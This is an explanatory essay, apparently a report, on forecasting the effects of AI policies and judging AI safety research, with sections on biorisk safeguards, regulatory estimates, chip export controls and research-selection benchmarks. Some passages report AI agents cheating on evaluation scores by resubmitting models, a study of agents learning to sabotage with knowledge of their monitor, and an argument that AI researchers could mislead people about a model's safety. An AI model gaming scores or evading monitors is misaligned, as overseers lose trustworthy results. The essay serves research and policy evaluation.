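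Most of these estimates will probably never be tested. The median economist gave each policy at most a 15% chance of being adopted in the United States by the end of 2026. Even if Congress funds retraining, an effect of 0.1 points would be hard to confirm from national statistics, because the standard deviation of the economists' combined forecast for growth in 2030 is about 1.5 points. A randomized trial could measure retraining's effect on the people offered it, but not on the whole economy.

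Economists might disagree about AI's effects because they have different views on how fast AI will progress, or on how the economy would respond to the same progress. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the speed of progress was the main source of disagreement. Karger and colleagues tested this using the forecasts of growth and other economic measures, but not the policy estimates. They split each forecast's variance into the average variance within AI scenarios and the variance between the scenarios' averages, then split each part into individual economists' uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

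| Source of variance in economists' forecasts of 2030 growth | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy was therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI. The pace of AI progress matters little here because the economists did not expect it to change growth much by 2030. Their median forecast was 2.0% growth with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. Some of the disagreement about the economy may be about AI, since respondents could picture different AI abilities when they read the description of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues think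 this had a limited effect, because most respondents described similar abilities in their written explanations. If they are right, learning how fast AI will advance would resolve little of the economists' disagreement.

### Safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to the measures AI safety funders care about. In this 2025 study, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities, and if companies and governments adopted safeguards.

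| Condition | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the first kind of safeguard, companies would keep the most capable models' weights private and protect the models against tricks that get around their refusals. Under the second, governments would require firms that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median forecasts imply that the two together would remove about 90% of the added risk.

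Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If experts had followed the conditional forecast, their estimate for 2028 should have risen toward 1.5%. But later that year, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

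The two surveys had different panels, which may explain the lack of change. Participants in the first may also have taken a high test score as a sign that AI would be more dangerous in other ways. If so, their 1.5% was a forecast for a world with those other dangers, and AI reached the high score without them.

Parry and colleagues also checked one set of forecasts against a result. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's use in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) did. With so few successes, the trial can't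 rule out a modest benefit from AI, but the forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 people in the AI group completing the tasks.

If models gave novices little help in mid-2025, safeguards against that help would have prevented little harm at the time. The trial provides less evidence about newer models or trained biologists. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

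### The policies experts want and the policies they expect

The economic and biological forecasts both assume that a government adopts the measure, so whether governments will adopt and enforce it needs a separate forecast. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European experts about this in mid-2024 using a *policy Delphi*, a multi-round survey designed to bring out differences of opinion. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. In the first round, experts rated how probable and desirable various developments were, on scales from 1 to 5.

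Of those who answered, 86% wanted strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Nearly half wanted governments to severely restrict larger models on safety grounds, and 9% thought they would. About 80% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up.

In the second round, 84% of respondents said enforcement resources were important for keeping the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, effective as the technology changes. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. Four fifths opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, but only three of the 41 responses across both rounds came from industry.

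Enforcement, which the experts emphasized, matters for the other forecasts too. For example, if safeguards would cut the risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, but only if they are well enforced, and the chance of good enforcement is 50%, the expected reduction is about 0.43 points.

Ratings like these are hard to check later. About a third of the experts thought it likely that the AI Act's approach would prove "future-proof", but the question included no date or test for deciding whether it had. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used a more precise question, and its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute could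 rule that this did not count because both models had already been released.

### What agreement among experts can prove

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reach their views independently. Suppose a law is initially as likely to help as not, and ten experts, each with a 60% chance of being right, all say it helps. If they judged independently, the odds that it helps are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. If they all relied on the same paper, which has a 60% chance of being right, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

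Experts on AI policy read much of the same research and watch the same AI tests, so they are probably closer to the second case. In the laboratory trial, the superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all expected AI to help and overestimated how many novices would succeed with it. The virologists knew the laboratory work well, but their median forecast was the highest, at 40%, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. There were only 17 virologists, so chance could explain that difference.

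Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* calculates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped more science graduates make dangerous pathogens and plan attacks. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. Their estimates are not an independent check because they had read the calculation.

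Views can also converge without becoming more accurate. The forecasts of epidemic risk were much closer together after people saw the trial's result and one another's answers. The result was evidence, but seeing other people's answers would have drawn the forecasts together even if most of them were wrong.

If experts agree, the advice a legislator gets won't depend much on which expert they ask. Wide disagreement is also useful to know about, because forecasts 200 times apart can't all be close to the truth.

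Researchers can also check whether one person's forecasts are consistent with each other without waiting for the outcome. In the treaty example, the overall risk has to be 0.24 × 3.7% + 0.76 × 2.4%, or 2.7%. Someone who gives those conditional forecasts and an overall risk of 5% has made a mistake. When Karger and colleagues compared economists' overall forecasts with their forecasts for rapid AI progress, between 11% and 21% of the answers were inconsistent, depending on the question. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

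## AI and technology policies compared with what was predicted

Since the early 1980s, American agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them. Economists have compared some of these estimates, mostly for rules on pollution or workplace safety, with what happened. The results give a rough base rate for the accuracy of forecasts about AI laws.

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official cost estimates for 28 rules with later assessments. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports 34 comparisons, 22 of them about benefits or effectiveness. The White House budget office published its own review in 2005, which *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarizes. The reviews generally count an estimate as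 accurate if it was within about 25% of the later figure.

| Review | Estimates checked | Too high | Too low | Roughly accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | Costs of 28 rules | 14 (50%) | 3 (11%) | 11 (39%), accurate or unclear |
| Budget office | Costs of 40 rules | 16 (40%) | 12 (30%) | 12 (30%) |
| Morgenstern | Costs, 12 comparisons | 10 (83%) | 2 (17%) | 0 |
| Morgenstern | Benefits, 22 comparisons | 10 (45%) | 6 (27%) | 6 (27%) |

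Regulators overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them, but there is less independent evidence for this than the table suggests. The budget office took nine of its rules from Harrington and colleagues, so the two samples overlap. Nine of Morgenstern's ten cost overestimates come from two programmes: efficiency standards for five household appliances and a loan scheme for sewage works in four states.

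Regulators can overestimate the costs of most rules without being biased, as Simpson points out. Suppose they forecast a cost of $100 million for each of ten rules, and nine cost $70 million each while the tenth costs $370 million. Nine of the ten forecasts were too high, but the average forecast matched the average cost. Simpson found only 18 rules with usable figures for total costs. Those figures were consistent with no bias, but the individual estimates ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times the actual cost.

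### Why official estimates miss

Regulators often leave innovation out of their cost estimates, because they have to show that companies can comply using existing methods. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in the 1990s, industry estimates of the cost were as high as $1,500 a ton. By the end of the decade, permits to emit a ton sold for about $150. According to the working paper *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), one reason for the difference was that the equipment for cleaning the smoke removed about 95% of the gas instead of the expected 80% to 85%.

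Regulators can also expect too much from innovation. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set targets for renewable fuel, it expected large amounts of cheap fuel made from grasses and farm waste. Producers made far less than that, and in 2013 and 2014 the price of the credits that fuel suppliers needed exceeded the agency's cost estimates by as much as 1,400%.

Total costs can also fall below the forecast because a rule achieves less than planned. Suppose a government expects a law to make 20 AI developers spend $5 million a year each on outside testing, or $100 million in total. If only 12 comply, the total is $60 million. A reviewer would record an overestimate of costs, although the forecast of $5 million per developer was right and eight developers did no testing. Harrington and colleagues found that errors of this kind explain much of the difference between their results for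 total costs and for unit costs. For rules from the EPA and the workplace safety agency, estimates of unit costs were too low about as often as they were too high.

Companies also comply in ways that regulators don't expect. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that companies had done so for ten of the rules. For example, the agency expected most car factories to install equipment to treat paint fumes, but the manufacturers switched to cleaner paint, which was much cheaper. For eight rules, the agency had misjudged what would have happened anyway, such as the course of fuel prices. The agency also changed four of the rules after issuing them. Fraas and colleagues could not conclude whether the agency generally overestimates or underestimates costs.

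A forecaster has no good reason to assume that official estimates for an AI law err in a particular direction. The forecaster should still allow for a large error, and for developers complying in a way that the estimators didn't consider.

### The White House commitments

Compliance with a policy is easier to check than its effects, and researchers have checked compliance with one early AI policy in detail. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. The White House called the commitments a critical step toward responsible AI, but that prediction is too vague to score.

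Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for evidence in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Two researchers judged every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. They disagreed partly because the commitments were vaguely worded.

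The scores measure what companies disclose as well as what they do. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and some have good reasons to keep them secret. Some high scores are also hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either.

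Even a perfect score would show only that a company did what it promised, not that it did so because of the promise. If a company meets 80% of the criteria and would have met 75% without the commitments, the commitments raised its score by five points. For example, all 16 companies publish their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

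Evidence that compliance makes AI safer is also missing. A company can test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the results and release it without fixing anything. Compliance would be a useful surrogate outcome only if the actions that earn high scores also prevented accidents.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading developers, averaged 74%, which supporters of voluntary agreements can cite in favor of that approach. Critics can point out that none of the six had kept every promise nearly a year and a half after signing, and that the government had set up no way of checking. The scores don't show whether a law would have achieved more.

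### Four years of controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This policy has a record of outcomes as well as compliance, while the commitments have a record only of compliance. The table gives three well-known statements about the policy. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and supports the controls, and Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the chipmaker that loses sales because of them.

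| Statement | Precise enough to score? |
|---|---|
| The United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips (Sullivan, September 2022) | No. This is an aim, with no size or date |
| If China can't buy American chips, it will build its own (Huang, May 2023) | Only the direction. He gave no quantity or date |
| If China can't get millions of chips, only America and its allies will at first have AI smarter than almost all humans, probably in 2026 or 2027 (Amodei, January 2025) | Partly. It has dates, but people can dispute whether AI has reached that level, and it applies only if China lacks the chips |

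More precise forecasts have appeared since, but it is too early to check them. For example, analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese makers to supply nearly all of China's AI accelerator market.

**Smuggling.** Many restricted chips have reached China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces three likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, measured by power use. At one to two kilowatts per chip, that is roughly a million chips,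 so the condition in Amodei's prediction may not have held.

Nobody has an exact count of the chips diverted to China. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of such diversion. In December 2026 he told senators that he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025, but he did not say how many chips were involved (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

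**Computing power.** Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The two are different kinds of evidence about the policy, because smuggling broke the rules, but until November 2026 the rules let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

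Knowing that a large share of China's computing power comes from smuggled and rented chips isn't enough to judge how well the export controls work. Suppose China has 40 units of computing power, 19 of them from such chips. If it would have had 100 units without the controls, they cut its total by 60%, but if it would have had 45, they cut it by only 11%.

**Chinese chip output.** *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese makers had 41% of their home market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. That fits Huang's prediction, but market share can rise without any growth in output. For example, if Chinese makers sell 5 chips and Nvidia sells 95, the Chinese share is 5%. If controls reduce Nvidia's sales to 7 and Chinese sales stay at 5, the Chinese share rises to 42%.

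Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect the controls to keep Huawei from catching up by 2030.

**Model quality.** *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models are months behind and that the gap may grow to as much as nine months. The gap in chip output is much wider. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a 25-fold gap in output is like being 2.7 years behind. Chinese developers have probably done better than that partly by using foreign chips and by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A forecaster could therefore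 have predicted chip output correctly and still been wrong about model quality.

Supporters and critics of the controls interpret this record differently. McGuire, a supporter, blames the smuggling on poor enforcement and wants stricter rules. On this view, Chinese companies went to great trouble to get American chips because their own suppliers could not replace them. Critics say the controls let many chips through and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who expect some of both. They think tighter controls will partly limit access to computing power, while demand for cheap AI services speeds the move to Chinese chips.

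Deciding between these readings requires knowing how many chips China would have bought and made without the controls. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, so some of the growth would have happened anyway.

The policy also kept changing. The US government tightened the rules in 2023, so a forecast from 2022 was about a policy that lasted only a year in its original form. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the government confirmed in May 2026 that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence, after a possible 18-month gap in enforcement that officials dispute. In November it restricted remote access and began requiring licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

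### Comparing changes instead of levels

Economists often use *difference-in-differences* to estimate what would have happened without a policy. They take the change in a group the policy covers and subtract the change in a group it doesn't. Suppose a law requires some AI developers to have their models tested, and researchers record the share of serious flaws that developers fix before release.

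| Developers | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Not covered | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

The estimated effect is 30 − 20, or 10 percentage points. Looking only at the covered developers would give 30 points, and comparing the two groups only after the law would give 20. The method allows the groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that without the law both would have changed by the same amount.

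One of the studies Morgenstern describes used this method to check predictions about a pollution rule for American pulp and paper mills. Relative to mills outside the rule, the covered mills cut chloroform emissions almost exactly as much as the EPA had predicted. Other organic pollutants fell by about half as much as predicted, and particulate pollution did not fall significantly. Another study examined the loans to sewage works. The works that received loans were already discharging cleaner water than those that applied unsuccessfully, so anyone comparing the two groups only afterwards would have mistaken this existing difference for an effect of the loans.

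Mills discharge their waste locally, but AI developers sell the same model almost everywhere, so comparing states could miss a law's effect entirely. Comparing developers could understate the effect if those not covered by the law copy those that are. Suppose 8 of the 20 points gained by the uncovered developers came from copying. Without the law they would have gained 12 points, so its true effect on the covered developers, which gained 30, is 18 points rather than 10.

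Morgenstern warns of this problem wherever covered and uncovered companies share a market. He suggests drawing the comparison group from another industry. For AI, that industry would have to change as quickly and in the same way, and none is an obvious match.

There are also very few leading developers. Suppose a law covers three of six, and those three improve more than all the others. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so if the law did nothing, this would still happen one time in 20. Even the clearest possible result would therefore only just reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If the law covered only one of the six, the chance would be one in six.

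New technology can also make the comparison misleading. A law might cover only the largest developers, and they might start selling AI agents that act on their own while smaller companies don't. The number of serious flaws may then rise among the covered developers for reasons unrelated to the law, and the law would look harmful even if it prevented some flaws.

### Using the order in which governments act

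States and countries often adopt similar laws in different years, a pattern called *staggered adoption*. Researchers can compare early adopters with places that have not yet passed such a law, and do so again each time another government passes one. Repeating the comparison makes it less likely that an unrelated event in one place explains the result.

Comparing late adopters with early ones can mislead, because the effects of the early laws may still be growing. Suppose a law improves some measure of safety by 10 points in its first year and another 10 in its second, and nothing else changes. State A adopts it at the start of 2026 and state B a year later. Both states improve by 10 points during 2027, so using A as the comparison would suggest that B's law did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by comparing B only with states that have no such law, but fewer of those states remain as more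 adopt one.

The effects of AI laws are also hard to compare because the first large state to require audits may change how a developer works everywhere. If developers apply the procedures for Illinois's audits to all their models, a later law in Massachusetts could appear useless only because Illinois acted first. Laws adopted several years apart would govern very different models, so a difference between their first-year effects might come from the technology rather than the laws.

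### Building a comparison from several countries

When a policy affects a single country, researchers can construct a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other countries that matches the affected country's history before the policy. Suppose a country's AI computing capacity was 50 and 60 in the two years before export controls. In the same years, country A had 40 and 50, and country B had 70 and 80. Giving A a weight of two thirds and B a weight of one third reproduces the first country's figures: (2/3) × 40 + (1/3) × 70 = 50, and (2/3) × 50 + (1/3) × 80 = 60.

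After the controls, A reaches 58 and B reaches 94, so their weighted average is 70. If the country under controls reaches only 64, the estimated effect is a loss of 6 units. A longer history makes the match more convincing, since two years of figures could easily match by chance.

This method works poorly for the chip controls on China. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the average cannot exceed the highest value among the countries in it. Apart from the United States, no country had an AI industry as large as China's in 2022, so any average that matches China must include the United States. But the controls affected the United States too, since chips that Nvidia could not sell in China were available to American buyers. Singapore and Malaysia are also poor comparisons, because some of their chip imports were for Chinese customers.

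A good match before 2022 would also be weak evidence of a good match in later years. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's AI computing capacity becomes nearly 120 times as large in four years. Countries that looked alike when AI was a small industry could easily have diverged since then even without any controls.

These methods all need data from before a policy begins, and governments often fail to collect it. Fraas and colleagues recommend that when agencies adopt a rule, they decide how they will evaluate it and what data they need. Illinois's audits begin in about a year, so the state still has time to record how developers test their models now.

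## Predicting which safety research will pay off

Funders of AI safety research choose among proposals before anyone has run the experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety projects, such as measuring whether an AI agent gets better at sabotage when it can observe the system monitoring it. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one of these researchers confidently scored at least two points apart.

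The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time.

Much of the 60% could be luck. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the expected best score would be almost 60%. But two results suggest some real skill. Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to reason briefly, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. On the other 18 pairs, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that.

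Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. An earlier Astra model had forecast the results of economics trials fairly well, but that skill doesn't seem to carry over to judging safety proposals the way researchers do.

### What agreement with experts measures

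The reference answers in TASTE are researchers' opinions of proposed projects. Nobody carried out the projects, so when a model disagrees with the researchers, either could be wrong.

Agreement among researchers is also weak evidence that they are right. If two people each identify the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% would then mean each is right about 87% of the time. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree 77% of the time and each be right only half the time.

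The researchers could have some skill at predicting which proposals will succeed, despite their low agreement. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Two independent judges who were each right 62% of the time would agree about that often. Averaging several such judgements could produce good choices, as it did in Otis's study of policy trials.

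Part of the rise from 53% to 77% in Baig and colleagues' test came from keeping only clear preferences. The test therefore leaves out a funder's hardest decisions, which are between proposals that look about equally good. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, much less than a funder would spend on a large grant.

In recordings of the discussions, about 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the research itself, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. It takes experiments to find that out. Another 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

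Other tests use what researchers later did instead of these preferences. *TastyBench* (2025) asked models which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, though its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers in the same fields later published. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, rated the AI proposals furthest behind on expected chance of success. The comparison favored the human papers because projects that fail seldom become papers.

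### Research with an answer in half an hour

AI systems do much better when they can test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small language models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on several safety tests and tried again.

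For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, while the researchers submitted about four and could not revise them. If the quality of both groups' ideas had followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be expected to lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average idea, and the best of four about 1.0. The agents could therefore have won without having better ideas on average. Giving them a human idea to start from made no detectable difference, perhaps because so many rounds of testing soon make up for a poor start.

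The highest of 150 scores also exaggerates the quality of the winning method, because the score is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the ten winning methods on a test that the agents had never seen, and all ten beat the untrained model. Most gains also persisted in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

Much safety research can't be tested this quickly. A funder who had to choose one of the 150 methods without test scores would have to rely on judgement, and if that judgement were unrelated to the results, they could expect an average method. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is hard to turn into a score. Even when researchers can measure a failure, it may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues expect that to slow the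 search, since each attempt would take much longer.

A score can also be a poor measure of what the research is meant to achieve. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which AI agents did safety research. The measures the agents were trying to improve often didn't reflect what the researchers wanted, and the agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance.

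When no test can expose a mistake, more research may make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AIs doing safety research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even without intending to deceive them. Copies of the same model share training data and assumptions, so a hundred of their studies could all contain the same error.

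### Forecasting experiments before running them

Predictions about machine-learning experiments can be checked against results, which makes them a stricter test than expert preferences. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether experts and language models could tell which of two published research ideas had performed better. Teams of five experts were right on 49% of 45 pairs about language processing, no better than chance, though a sample that small could miss some skill. A model trained on the results of earlier papers and given a search tool got 64% of the same pairs right. Standard models did no better than chance on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

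Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked newer models to forecast how much a change to a program would affect its score. They had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares, ran the experiments, and analysed 269 of them. The last column of the table is calculated from their published figures.

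| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Direction correct | Actual change for each unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.62 |

If the effects of ideas follow a bell curve, picking the idea with the highest forecast gives a fraction of the best idea's advantage over an average one. That fraction is the square root of R², which is 70% for Opus 5.5. If the best idea would improve a score by 10 points more than an average idea, Opus 5.5's top choice would improve it by about 7 points more.

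Someone deciding which experiment to run needs to know what usually follows a forecast of a given size. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change 1 unit larger, the actual change was about 0.8 units larger, so its forecasts need shrinking by about a fifth, and the other models' by more. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea changed a score by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But even a well-calibrated forecaster will predict less than the largest results, because those depend partly on things nobody could foresee.

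These experiments were easier to forecast than most safety research because the models saw the exact code for each change. The researchers had also asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which probably made it easier to guess whether a change would help or hurt than it would be for a funder whose applicants all expect to succeed.

A funder can at least ask experts which results they think are predictable. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested predictions of experimental results in the natural sciences, experts were right about 20% of the time and AI models between 14% and 26%. But the experts were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% on those they considered least predictable. The models' confidence was not a comparably reliable guide to their accuracy.

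### Funders' records of their own forecasts

Staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, often write down forecasts when they recommend a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that they had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022, on grants for many causes besides AI, and had scored 743 of them as true or false. Those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

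A Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends on how often the events happen, and is 0.25 when half of them do, as roughly half did here. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Prieto puts it at 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting the events into two equal groups, with 69% happening in one and 31% in the other. So the staff mostly knew how confident to be, but were not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto notes that most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes to make.

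Staff gave eight events more than a 90% chance, and only slightly more than half of them happened. That looks like serious overconfidence, but eight forecasts is a small sample.

Accuracy had no clear relationship with how far ahead staff were forecasting, but only 13% of the forecasts were for four or more years ahead, and staff may have chosen easier questions for those. For example, a grantmaker might forecast whether a new institute will publish an important result within one year, but only whether it will still exist in five years.

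Staff also usually scored their own forecasts, and 487 were overdue for scoring. Many of Prieto's examples are forecasts about the grantee, such as whether it would hire analysts or whether the funder would want to renew the grant. An AI safety group could meet every milestone of this kind without making AI any safer.

GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly for health programmes in poor countries, has a similar record. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 of its forecasts, of which 198 had been resolved. Events that staff considered likely happened somewhat less often than they expected, and events they considered unlikely happened somewhat more often. GiveWell and the organizations it funds also often underestimated how long work would take. A safety project that finishes two years late may produce a method for a kind of model that is no longer in use.

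### Do review scores predict later output?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a much longer record of judging research proposals. Panels of scientists score each application, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the research that followed. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The relationship remained after Li and Agha accounted for the applicants' past publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers seemed to be judging more than reputation.

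Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) disputed the usefulness of this finding in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20% of applications and found that the scores poorly predicted which of these grants would be more productive. NIH often has to choose within this group, because it sometimes funds only about a tenth of applications.

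Both findings can be correct. With 130,000 grants, even a correlation of 0.1 between scores and output would be easy to detect. But at that correlation, if scores and output both followed bell curves, the better-scored of two grants would turn out more productive only about 53% of the time. Scores that predict output this weakly can slightly improve a large portfolio, but they are almost useless for choosing between two proposals.

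Both analyses cover only projects that the NIH funded, so they can't show how well reviewers identify bad proposals. Reviewers may be good at screening out hopeless applications but poor at ranking the rest. Citations are also a weak measure of success for safety research, because a paper can be widely cited for making models more capable.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Even when a research programme succeeds technically, people may disagree about whether it made AI safer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the best-known example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning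 from Human Preferences* (2017), they used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 human comparisons.

OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a surge of investment in AI. Some people concerned about AI risk concluded that the research had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

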